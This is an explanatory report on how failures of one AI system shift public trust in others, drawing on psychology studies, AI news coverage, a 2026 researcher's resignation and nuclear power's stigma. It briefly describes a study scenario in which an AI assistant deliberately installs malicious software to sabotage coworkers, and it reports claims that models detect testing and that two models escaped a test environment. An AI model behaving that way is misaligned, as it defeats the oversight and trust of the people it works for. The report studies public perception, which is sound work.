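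Expecting errors explained only part of this reluctance, accounting for 0.13 of the 0.52-point gap in Study 6a and 0.31 of the 1.04-point gap in Study 6b. Some of the rest may come from people who don't want an algorithm to decide their case, however accurate it is, and who would have said so without reading about any failure. The answers were also hypothetical, and a family short of rent money may apply even if it distrusts the software.

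### When an AI does something wrong

People may generalize from misconduct as well as from errors. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied moral spillover, in which a judgment of one individual's morals spreads to others. Participants read about an office assistant that disrupted its coworkers' work by deliberately downloading malicious software, so that it would have an excuse for falling behind. A control group read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure, a comparison that the benefits studies lacked.

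In Study 1, 720 people considered either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant, and judged chatbot assistants or personal assistants as a group. In Study 2, 684 people considered an assistant named Ezal, a name that a pilot study had found neither clearly human nor clearly artificial, and judged AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

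| Who acted | Group judged | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| A human assistant | Personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In Study 1, wrongdoing by a chatbot or a human made people think worse of the whole group, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In Study 2, the AI's wrongdoing still made people think worse of all AIs, but the human's did not make them think worse of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But AIs started with a better reputation than humans, and even after the AI's sabotage, people thought AIs less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans (4.15).

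Out-group homogeneity could explain the asymmetry, and so could inexperience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe a standard model of rational learning in which a belief counts as a number of past observations. If someone thinks a proportion *p* of a group behaves badly, and that belief is worth *n* observations, one more case of bad behavior changes it to:

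(*n* × *p* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

A person might expect 20% of a group's members to behave badly. If that estimate carries as much weight as four observations, one bad case raises it to 36%. If it carries as much weight as a thousand, one bad case raises it to 20.1%. Most people have dealt with thousands of humans and only a few AI systems, so they could react more strongly to one bad AI than to one bad human without any prejudice against outsiders.

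Manoli and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right. They also changed several things between the studies, including the name, the breadth of the group and whether participants rated both groups, so it is unclear which change protected humanity's reputation.

### Newer experiments

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, rather than to a belief that AI systems are all alike. Perceived inflexibility explains well why people would expect one system to repeat its mistake, but it explains less well why they would expect a different system to make the same mistake, unless they also assume that both systems started with the same flaw. A full explanation may therefore require both beliefs.

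People also carry expectations from one task to another when they use a single general-purpose system. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers' view that rational users would reset their beliefs between tasks seems too strict, because how well a system handles grammar is some evidence about its travel advice. Within each task, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as they would have under the researchers' model of a rational user, so they were slow to learn from the AI's mistakes as well as its successes.

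Other results suggest that feelings about one AI system have a limited effect on feelings about others. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with one (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). The conversation made them less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but it had little effect on their fear of more abstract or speculative uses. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether feelings about a general-purpose system transfer to narrow ones. But the participants mostly had a pleasant experience, and bad news about one system may affect feelings about others more.

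None of the experiments tests whether a narrow system's failure makes people more afraid of a general one, or whether a general system's misconduct makes them reject narrow software. Longoni and colleagues asked people about one benefits system after telling them about another. Manoli and colleagues asked about "AIs, in general", but participants may have pictured other chatbots. So the experiments can't show, for example, that a welfare scandal increases fear of superintelligence, or that a deceptive chatbot puts patients off software that reads mammograms.

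A direct test would have people read about an error by welfare software, a chatbot's misconduct or no failure, and then rate welfare software, chatbots and superintelligence. They should also rate an ordinary payroll program, to check whether they had simply lost faith in computers. Asking the same people again two months later, which the experiments so far didn't do, would show whether the effect lasts.

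### Self-driving cars

Surveys about self-driving cars give some idea of what happens outside the laboratory. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In April, 73% of US drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association (AAA) said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, up from 63% the previous December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). The question was about self-driving vehicles in general, although the crash involved one company's car. A year later the figure was 71% (Insurance Journal, 2019). In a later AAA survey, 6 in 10 were still afraid (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

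These figures are consistent with distrust spreading to other systems and lasting at least a year, but they are weak evidence for it. The surveys had no comparison group that hadn't heard of the crash, and other accidents were also in the news. Fear had been at 78% in early 2017, before Herzberg's death, so the 63% in December may have been unusually low and might have risen anyway.

The aftermath of a later accident shows that companies, at least, expect people to generalize. According to Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins* (2024), California revoked the robotaxi license of Cruise, a General Motors company, after an accident involving a pedestrian, and Cruise's rivals had to work to win the public's trust. Yet by then tens of thousands of people a week were using self-driving cars, and Waymo, the leading company, was expanding. Distrust may keep some people away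 while others continue to ride.

Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that one firm's crisis damages others when people easily connect the firms and see the failure as a sign of a problem across the whole category. Their examples include Cruise and Sports Illustrated. The magazine's AI-generated articles under fake authors' names brought scrutiny of other publishers. These examples illustrate the theory but don't measure how much trust the other firms lost. Whether people are being unfair to the other firms depends on whether the problem really does extend across the category.

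### When generalizing is warranted

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that system B is faulty, and then you learn that system A has failed. If B rests on the same model as A and shares its faults, B is faulty too. If the two are unrelated, A's failure is no evidence about B, and the chance stays at 20%. With *s* as the chance that they share their faults, the chance that B is faulty becomes:

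*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.20

If *s* is 5%, the result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%. If *s* is 50%, it is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 60%. Someone who barely raises their estimate from 20% is right in the first case but dangerously complacent in the second, where a jump to 60% is correct. The same jump would be a serious mistake in the first case.

Two products that share a model don't always share a fault. A customer service chatbot may give wrong answers because its maker connected it to an outdated database, and that fault wouldn't affect another product on the same model. If there is a 50% chance that A and B share a model, and a 50% chance that the fault lies in the model and not in something A's maker added, *s* is 25% and the chance that B is faulty is 40%.

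The benefits studies therefore can't establish that people overgeneralize. They show that people generalize more from algorithms than from humans, but a rating on a seven-point scale isn't a probability, and nobody measured how much the systems had in common. A large reaction is a mistake if Arkansas and Kentucky had their software built separately, because *s* is then small, but it is reasonable if they bought the software from the same company.

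Judging one AI product by another's failure is becoming more reasonable as more products run on a few general-purpose models. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. The Decoder reported a similar pattern in an analysis of more than 130 models, whose errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Some of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. These findings are about language models, so they are no reason to distrust a navigation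 app or an older program that calculates benefits by fixed rules.

The spread of shared models also complicates the advice to companies and governments. Wang and Laufer suggest that a firm caught up in a rival's crisis should explain how its own technology differs, and Study 3 by Longoni and colleagues suggests that this works. But a firm could reassure people just as effectively when its product runs on the same model that failed. A 2020 executive order required US agencies to disclose the AI systems they use. If such disclosures also named the underlying model and the contractor, someone who read about a failure in Arkansas could check whether Kentucky's system shared either one.

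## How news and institutions amplify AI risk

Psychologists who study transference give every participant the same short story about a failure. Outside the laboratory, people hear about most AI failures from journalists, campaigners, politicians or friends, who each decide what to pass on and how alarming to make it. Their choices could keep AI risks separate or lump them together, for example if reporters wrote about faulty welfare software and rogue superintelligence as one story.

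Researchers often analyze this process with the social amplification of risk framework. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm and economic damage, while some deadlier ones cause little concern.

### From an event to its ripples

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a report of harm. Few people witness it, so most learn about it through signals, which are messages about what happened and what it means. The signals pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include scientists, the agencies and companies that manage the risk, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. The people at each station ignore most of the information that reaches them, interpret the rest and send on a new version.

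Suppose an auditor finds that a state's benefits software wrongly rejects 2% of claims. The agency's press office calls the figure low. A newspaper leads with a family that lost its home, and a campaigner shares the article with the comment that AI is ruining lives. Someone who sees only the comment won't know the error rate or which software made the mistakes. The press office made the problem seem smaller, the newspaper made it seem larger, and the campaigner also extended it from one program to all of AI.

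Four features of the information can strengthen a signal about risk: its volume, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it brings to mind. Nuclear energy's symbol was the mushroom cloud, and AI's may be *The Terminator*, which some people mentioned when Pew asked what type of AI they think of first.

People's responses, such as avoiding a product or demanding a law, then have further effects. Kasperson and colleagues compare these to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects reach the victims first, then the company responsible, and sometimes the rest of the industry or other technologies. In the 1980s, Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

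Researchers have less evidence of ripples from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from workshops in which members of the British public discussed ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants brought up the controversy over fracking for gas, complained that "they told us it was safe", and were wary of new assurances. They carried over their distrust of experts and policymakers, which people can do without believing that the two technologies fail in the same way. If distrust of AI spreads like this, a company can't do much to restore trust by explaining how its software differs from a rival's.

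Stations can also weaken signals, which is called attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues' examples from 1988 include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which kill many people without causing much alarm. Attenuation can start before journalists hear of a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied ethylene dibromide, a cancer-causing pesticide, mainly in food and groundwater because the public was worried about those. The agency knew that leaded gasoline also released the chemical into the air, but the press and politicians heard only about the food and water. Errors by AI that scores benefit claims or loans, which the victims may never notice, seem likely to be attenuated too.

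Whether people at the stations strengthen a signal depends partly on the event's signal value, or how far they take it as a warning of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider concern because people understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control. Kasperson and colleagues list an official's resignation on grounds of conscience among the events with potentially high signal value. They suggest people take it to mean that managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted.

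### Is the framework too flexible?

The framework's language of signals and stations can make the public sound passive. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and other public bodies, examined British newspaper and television reporting from the first half of 1999 and how people responded to it. The researchers rejected the idea that the public passively absorbs expert knowledge, because people combined the news with personal experience and other sources. They thought the framework was useful for raising questions but could not fully explain the media's effects. This criticism is only partly fair to the 1988 article, which says that each recipient also filters and interprets signals but gives little detail on how.

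A more serious objection is that the framework is hard to prove wrong. If a hazard causes an outcry, a researcher can say that society amplified it, and if it doesn't, that society attenuated it. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues note in *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025) that researchers have long complained about the lack of plain criteria for deciding when amplification has happened. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center, raises the question of whether amplification makes a risk "louder or riskier". More coverage of a chatbot's mistakes makes them louder, and it could also make the world riskier if it led people to drop a useful medical service.

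The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats experts' estimates as correct and everyone else's as distortions. The 1988 article denies this and argues that amplification can correct experts who have defined harm too narrowly. Yet it introduces the problem as one of minor risks that cause major reactions, which requires someone to judge which risks are minor.

In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues replied that they had offered a framework, not a theory. They argue that it doesn't have to predict outcomes because it helps researchers organize evidence and find hypotheses to test. They also accept that it needs revising for social media, where platform algorithms can determine which messages spread. The reply is reasonable, but it is a large concession. A study of the US opioid crisis in the same journal issue found that the framework helped organize the history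 but couldn't show whether society's response was appropriate.

For AI, the framework can help identify who strengthened a warning, but it can't support the claim that the public overreacted. That claim requires an agreed estimate of the danger, and there is none for loss of control.

### What AI news covers

Journalists could lump AI risks together by covering them in the same way or in the same article. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the US, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and summarize the harms in each article, then sort them into seven categories from an MIT database of AI risks. This gave them 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.

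Coverage varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles that mentioned malicious use ranged from 31% in the US to 39% in Australia. In every country, journalists paid the least attention to risks such as relying too much on AI or losing one's independence to it.

Within the US, coverage also varied with the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of harm.

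| Kind of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The examples explain the surprising figures for discrimination. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of color, and about ChatGPT being skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against people of color, and about Porscha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. Readers on both sides could tell a pollster that they worry about AI bias and mean opposite things. Coverage in the AI safety and failures category differed in a similar way, with left-leaning outlets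 writing about chatbots' weak safeguards and right-leaning ones about the possible end of humanity.

These results are some evidence against the idea that journalists lump AI's dangers together. The average article mentioned about three harms, but they tended to be of similar kinds. Among US articles, the shares for the five most common categories add up to 128%, so the average article covered only about 1.3 of those five, while an article that lumped all of AI's dangers together would have covered most of them.

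Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by harm, not by type of AI. An article about mortgage software and one about a biased chatbot would both count as discrimination, whether or not the journalists said which kind of AI was involved. To test whether journalists lump the technologies together, someone would have to record which system each article was about and whether the journalist made that clear. The researchers could also download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, so the sample is limited to those that were free online. Newspapers with paywalls may draw finer distinctions.

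### Press and public in South Korea

If journalists determine what people worry about, readers' comments should resemble the articles they respond to. Kim and Jung (2025) tested this in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, using 56,468 Korean articles that mentioned generative AI and 68,393 comments on them. The articles appeared on Naver, South Korea's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. For each article, the researchers took up to ten comments with the most likes minus dislikes.

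Software grouped sentences from the articles, and whole comments, by topic. The six largest news topics all concerned business and technology, including cloud services, chipmakers and share prices. Comments were also often about shares and smartphones, but readers brought up video game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and self-driving cars too. One comment that the software grouped under cryptocurrency called ChatGPT a man-made disaster and compared it to *The Terminator*. Some readers of news about generative AI were evidently thinking about other technologies as well.

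To compare the risks that each group discussed, Kim and Jung turned the topics and the definitions of 22 known risks into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then calculated how similar each pair was:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

*A* is the vector for a risk and *B* the vector for a topic. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The table shows the five highest-scoring risks next to those an earlier study found most prominent in the South Korean government's guidelines.

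| Rank | Government guidelines | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks of sensitive information | Cybersecurity (0.58) | Misuse (0.51) |
| 2 | Hallucination | Misuse (0.56) | Industry disruption (0.51) |
| 3 | Privacy | Industry disruption (0.52) | Governance (0.49) |
| 4 | Intellectual property | Governance (0.51) | Labor market (0.48) |
| 5 | Bias | Hallucination (0.51) | Leaks of sensitive information (0.48) |

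Officials put hallucination, where a model makes things up, second among AI risks, while journalists put it fifth. Jobs were in the commenters' top five but not the journalists'. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified risks but had limited influence on the public.

The evidence for a divide between press and public is weaker than the ranking suggests. News articles and comments share three of their top five risks. Kim and Jung say that a similarity below 0.5 usually isn't meaningful, and only two of the comments' five scores reach 0.5. The scores measure how alike two texts are, so a comment that mocked fears about jobs could score as high as one that shared them. The study didn't follow readers over time, so it can't show whether an article changed anyone's mind.

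News about one risk can also take space from news about others. Bryce and colleagues analyzed 271,854 US news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that Covid-19 coverage reduced coverage of other risks. Hanna and Bender's critique of AI doomsday talk implies this kind of displacement, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't test for it. Covid-19 was an extreme case, though, and nobody knows whether stories about rogue AI displace stories about welfare software or make editors want more of both.

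### The warnings of September 2026

In autumn 2026, a warning about one kind of AI reached an unusually large audience. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said the companies weren't acting responsibly and were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence.

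In the framework's terms, Coxon's resignation was the event, and it closely fits the 1988 article's example of an official who quits for reasons of conscience. The resignation harmed nobody, but the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classed it as an "AI Hazard" because the warning pointed to plausible future harm.

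A company can usually weaken such a signal by disputing it, but Evan Hubinger, who is in charge of Anthropic's alignment science, strengthened this one. By the next morning he had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for the problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other Anthropic safety researchers largely backed Coxon's account. Kasperson and colleagues observed in 1988 that people tend to believe a claim more when they hear it from several sources.

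Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. For Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, Lichtenberg reports roughly 1 million views in the first 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million. Coxon's post thus had roughly 14 to 100 times as many views as Sharma's, depending on when they were counted. Views measure how often X displayed a post, so they are weak evidence of how many people it persuaded.

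Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain urged an international treaty on superintelligence. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

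President Trump at first dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, calling them a "hoax" on September 14, the AP reported. On September 29 he signed the order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and on October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). The public warnings may have contributed to this shift, but announcing a task force doesn't show that Trump shared the fear. "Super Intelligence" also covered far more than Coxon's warning, since Trump's order had already applied the name to all AI.

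### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg argues that a warning about extinction found an audience mainly because people were already angry about data centers, partly over electricity bills. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, few people objected to data centers. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates.

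If Lichtenberg is right, this is an example of the public lumping AI risks together, though the people doing it needn't be confused. Someone can know that a data center near their home won't end humanity and still be readier to believe the worst of the companies that want to build it, much as the British workshop participants remembered fracking. But Lichtenberg's argument relies on timing. Researchers could test it by checking whether the post persuaded more people in places with disputes over data centers than in similar places without them.

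Lichtenberg also suggests that the post may have spread partly because it got early attention. A post that gets such attention by luck can reach far more people than an identical one that doesn't, so Coxon's large audience isn't evidence that he was right.

### Which worries moved

If warnings about superintelligence made people more afraid of AI in general, worries about jobs, privacy and bias should have risen along with worry about extinction. Polls can test this only if they repeat the same questions, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The table shows some American trends.

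| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Workers very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
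| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Most of the rise in worry about jobs probably came before Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University had recorded a rise by March. Gallup's figure appeared a week after the post, in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), but Gallup usually asks workers about this in August. Pew's June survey had also found growing concern about AI and about job losses, as *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported. Gallup (2026) found the sharpest fall in trust among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%.

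Worry about extinction, by contrast, rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had three years of news about AI, so the amount of coverage can't explain the difference. Liberals and conservatives may have heard different stories, as Allaham and colleagues' results suggest, or taken cues from different politicians. Because the comparison covers three years, it can't isolate the effect of September.

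Worries about different AI risks don't always rise together. YouGov polls found that between March 2025 and later that year, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose, while the share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell. That would be unlikely if a single level of fear determined both answers. But the jobs question measured expectations, not worry, and someone can expect fewer jobs without minding much.

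British polls also give little sign that fear of catastrophe changed how people use AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about the technology. In YouGov's later article, *Britons are concerned about AI*, the main concerns were privacy and trust, and half of Britons still used AI every week. Under the framework, we would expect people to avoid a technology with a bad reputation, but so far many have kept using AI.

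Concern also differs from salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters completed on June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in late October, seven weeks after Coxon's post. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much AI's salience changed in between.

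### Amplification or a growing danger

Coxon's post may have made people more worried about AI, but they also had new reasons to worry. He told Axios that recent cyber incidents at the leading AI companies had made the danger evident, and that models now detect when researchers are testing them. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sealed test environment before July. That month, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. A person who grew more afraid of AI that autumn may have been responding to these events, to the publicity, to a new model they had tried at work, or to the midterm election campaign.

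These causes overlapped, so the order of events can't separate them. Coxon resigned partly because of what he had seen of the technology, so the publicity and AI's growing abilities weren't independent.

Ordinary polls would also miss a modest effect. If two polls each ask 1,000 people a question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error for the change between them is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

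Gallup's measure of job worry had been rising by about 0.6 points a month. A poll taken a month after Coxon's post would need to show a rise of about 5 points before anyone could distinguish the post's effect from the existing trend and from chance.

A survey that interviewed some people every day could do better, because a jump in worry on September 9 would be hard to attribute to slow changes in AI's abilities. If it also asked about extinction, jobs, loan decisions and medical software, researchers could see whether worry about one risk jumped along with worry about the others.

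## Nuclear power: how a technology becomes stigmatized

When a warning raises worry about a technology, the worry may fade within weeks or last for decades. Researchers call the lasting kind technology stigma, which leads people to shun a technology and whatever they associate with it. Nuclear power is the best-known case, and people have lumped power stations together with bombs, waste and even medical scanners.

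In a 1995 article reprinted in *Risk, Media and Stigma* (2013), Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic trace the word "stigma" to ancient Greece, where it meant a mark placed on a person to show disgrace. They argue that people shun a stigmatized thing partly because it is dangerous and partly because it has spoiled something good. Stigma often starts with an accident or a report of contamination. The table lists the features that stigmatized technologies, places and products tend to share, each with an example from nuclear energy.

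| Feature | Nuclear example |
|---|---|
| People dread the consequences and don't choose the exposure | A meltdown near a town |
| The harm falls unevenly | One state stores the whole country's waste |
| Nobody knows how large the harm is or how long it will last | Waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years |
| Something violates people's sense of what is right or natural | Fallout in children's milk |
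| People doubt the competence or honesty of those in charge | Contamination around weapons plants |

The list is descriptive and doesn't specify how many of the features a technology needs to become stigmatized, so it can't predict which technology people will shun next.

Stigma can spread far from the hazard. *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994) describes what happened after children in Goiânia, Brazil, came into contact with radioactive cesium. Hotels elsewhere in the country refused guests from the city, people stoned cars from the region, and pilots refused to fly with Goiânia residents on board. A word can carry stigma too. When researchers asked people what the word "chemicals" brought to mind, the most common answer was "dangerous" or something similar, although table salt is also a chemical.

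Shunning something is sometimes sensible. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) points out that restaurants with poor hygiene deserve their bad reputation, and that the fear of getting one may keep other restaurants clean. Stigma does harm when it is out of proportion to the danger or attached to the wrong target.

### From bombs to power stations

People had extravagant fears about nuclear energy long before anyone built a bomb or a reactor. *Images of nuclear energy*, by the historian Spencer Weart, begins in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactivity turns one element into another. Within a year, Soddy announced that a man who could release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth. People's hopes were just as extravagant, and by 1930 companies were selling about 100 patent medicines that contained radium, as cures for ailments from warts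 to baldness.

Weart dates the change to the 1950s. Radioactive dust from a hydrogen bomb test killed a Japanese fisherman, and protests against fallout spread around the world. The protest leaders were more worried about nuclear war, but they saw some hope of stopping fallout. Radiation came to seem like the ultimate pollution, and by around 1970 people had extended that image to civilian reactors and their waste.

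Surveys show how closely people came to associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Before the first major American reactor accident, Slovic and two colleagues asked people to describe a typical reactor accident. The answers resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war, as Slovic (1994) reports in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power*. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, but experts had encouraged the mistake. Their earliest technical assessments included worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths, and those got enormous publicity. De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) argue in *Nuclear Cognition* that the public still tends to conflate nuclear energy with nuclear weapons, and that people also associate it with fossil fuels, even though it emits almost no carbon.

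People still distinguished between sources of radiation. In the early study of 30 hazards, two of three groups of laypeople rated nuclear power the riskiest, but all three ranked medical X-rays in the bottom half. A patient can refuse an X-ray and expects to benefit from it, which may explain the difference. People also reacted differently to reactors and waste. In a survey of convention attendees, about 3% said they would avoid a conference within 100 miles of a reactor, while 23% would avoid one near a repository for high-level waste.

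The link with weapons also has some basis in fact. The physicist Richard Wilson, an advocate of nuclear power, listed ways the industry had helped bombs spread. By his account, Canada sold India a reactor in the 1960s that India used to make plutonium for bombs, and France agreed to sell Pakistan a plutonium plant before canceling the order. Wilson still called it a myth that bombs and power stations are inseparable. The connection gives people a reason to oppose reactor exports, but not to expect the local power station to explode like the Hiroshima bomb.

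### Three Mile Island

Researchers most often illustrate signal value with the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, which began on March 28, 1979. Pumps failed and one of the two reactors shut down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators, misled about how much water was left, cut back the emergency supply, and the core partly melted.

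The accident at Three Mile Island caused little physical harm. About 2 million people in the area received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the radiation released had no detectable health effects, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US reactors. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened two weeks earlier. When the governor suggested that pregnant women and young children might leave, 144,000 people evacuated, 39% of those living within 15 miles.

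The whole industry then paid for one plant's accident. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an engineering history, attributes huge increases in operating costs to the tighter regulation that followed, and reports that many utilities canceled or abandoned planned plants. Kunreuther and Slovic estimated that if a similar accident happened again, the public's reaction could cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars by closing plants for a long time. They argue that safety decisions should take those costs into account:

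yearly value of a safety upgrade = fall in the yearly chance of an accident × (direct cost + cost of the reaction)

Suppose an upgrade lowers the annual chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The accident would do $2 billion of direct damage, and the public reaction would cost another $50 billion. The upgrade is worth $2 million a year if the operator counts only the direct damage, and $52 million if it counts both. Other companies would bear much of the total cost, so an operator acting in its own interest would spend too little on safety. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners set up an institute to police one another.

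People who took the accident as a warning about other plants were partly right. Investigators found faults in equipment, instruments and operator training, and the NRC ordered changes across the industry. In terms of the earlier example about AI products, other plants were likely to share the fault. The public was wrong about the radiation released, but had good reason to think that the operators were less in control than they had claimed.

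It is harder to say how far fear itself stopped reactors from being built. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) concluded that the industry's main obstacle by then was cost. But fear had probably raised the cost. Wilson thought costs rose mainly because people came to feel that operators should spend more on safety. One Massachusetts plant tripled its staff after 1970, and Wilson wasn't sure that such spending had made plants safer.

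### Chernobyl, Fukushima and Germany

In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, including Germany. The reactor was a Soviet type that Western countries didn't use, yet the disaster shaped German politics for decades. A government that included the Green Party took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline for the newest reactors into the 2030s. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in Japan. An estimated 250,000 Germans joined protests over the following weeks, and by May the government had returned to the 2022 deadline. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed immediately.

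In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the closures. They trained a model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the highest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far smaller than that cost.

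In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans favored the nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the expected cost of a nuclear accident and pay less attention to pollution. Coal smoke kills people one at a time, through illnesses that doctors can rarely trace to a particular chimney, so the public gets almost no warning of the danger from these deaths.

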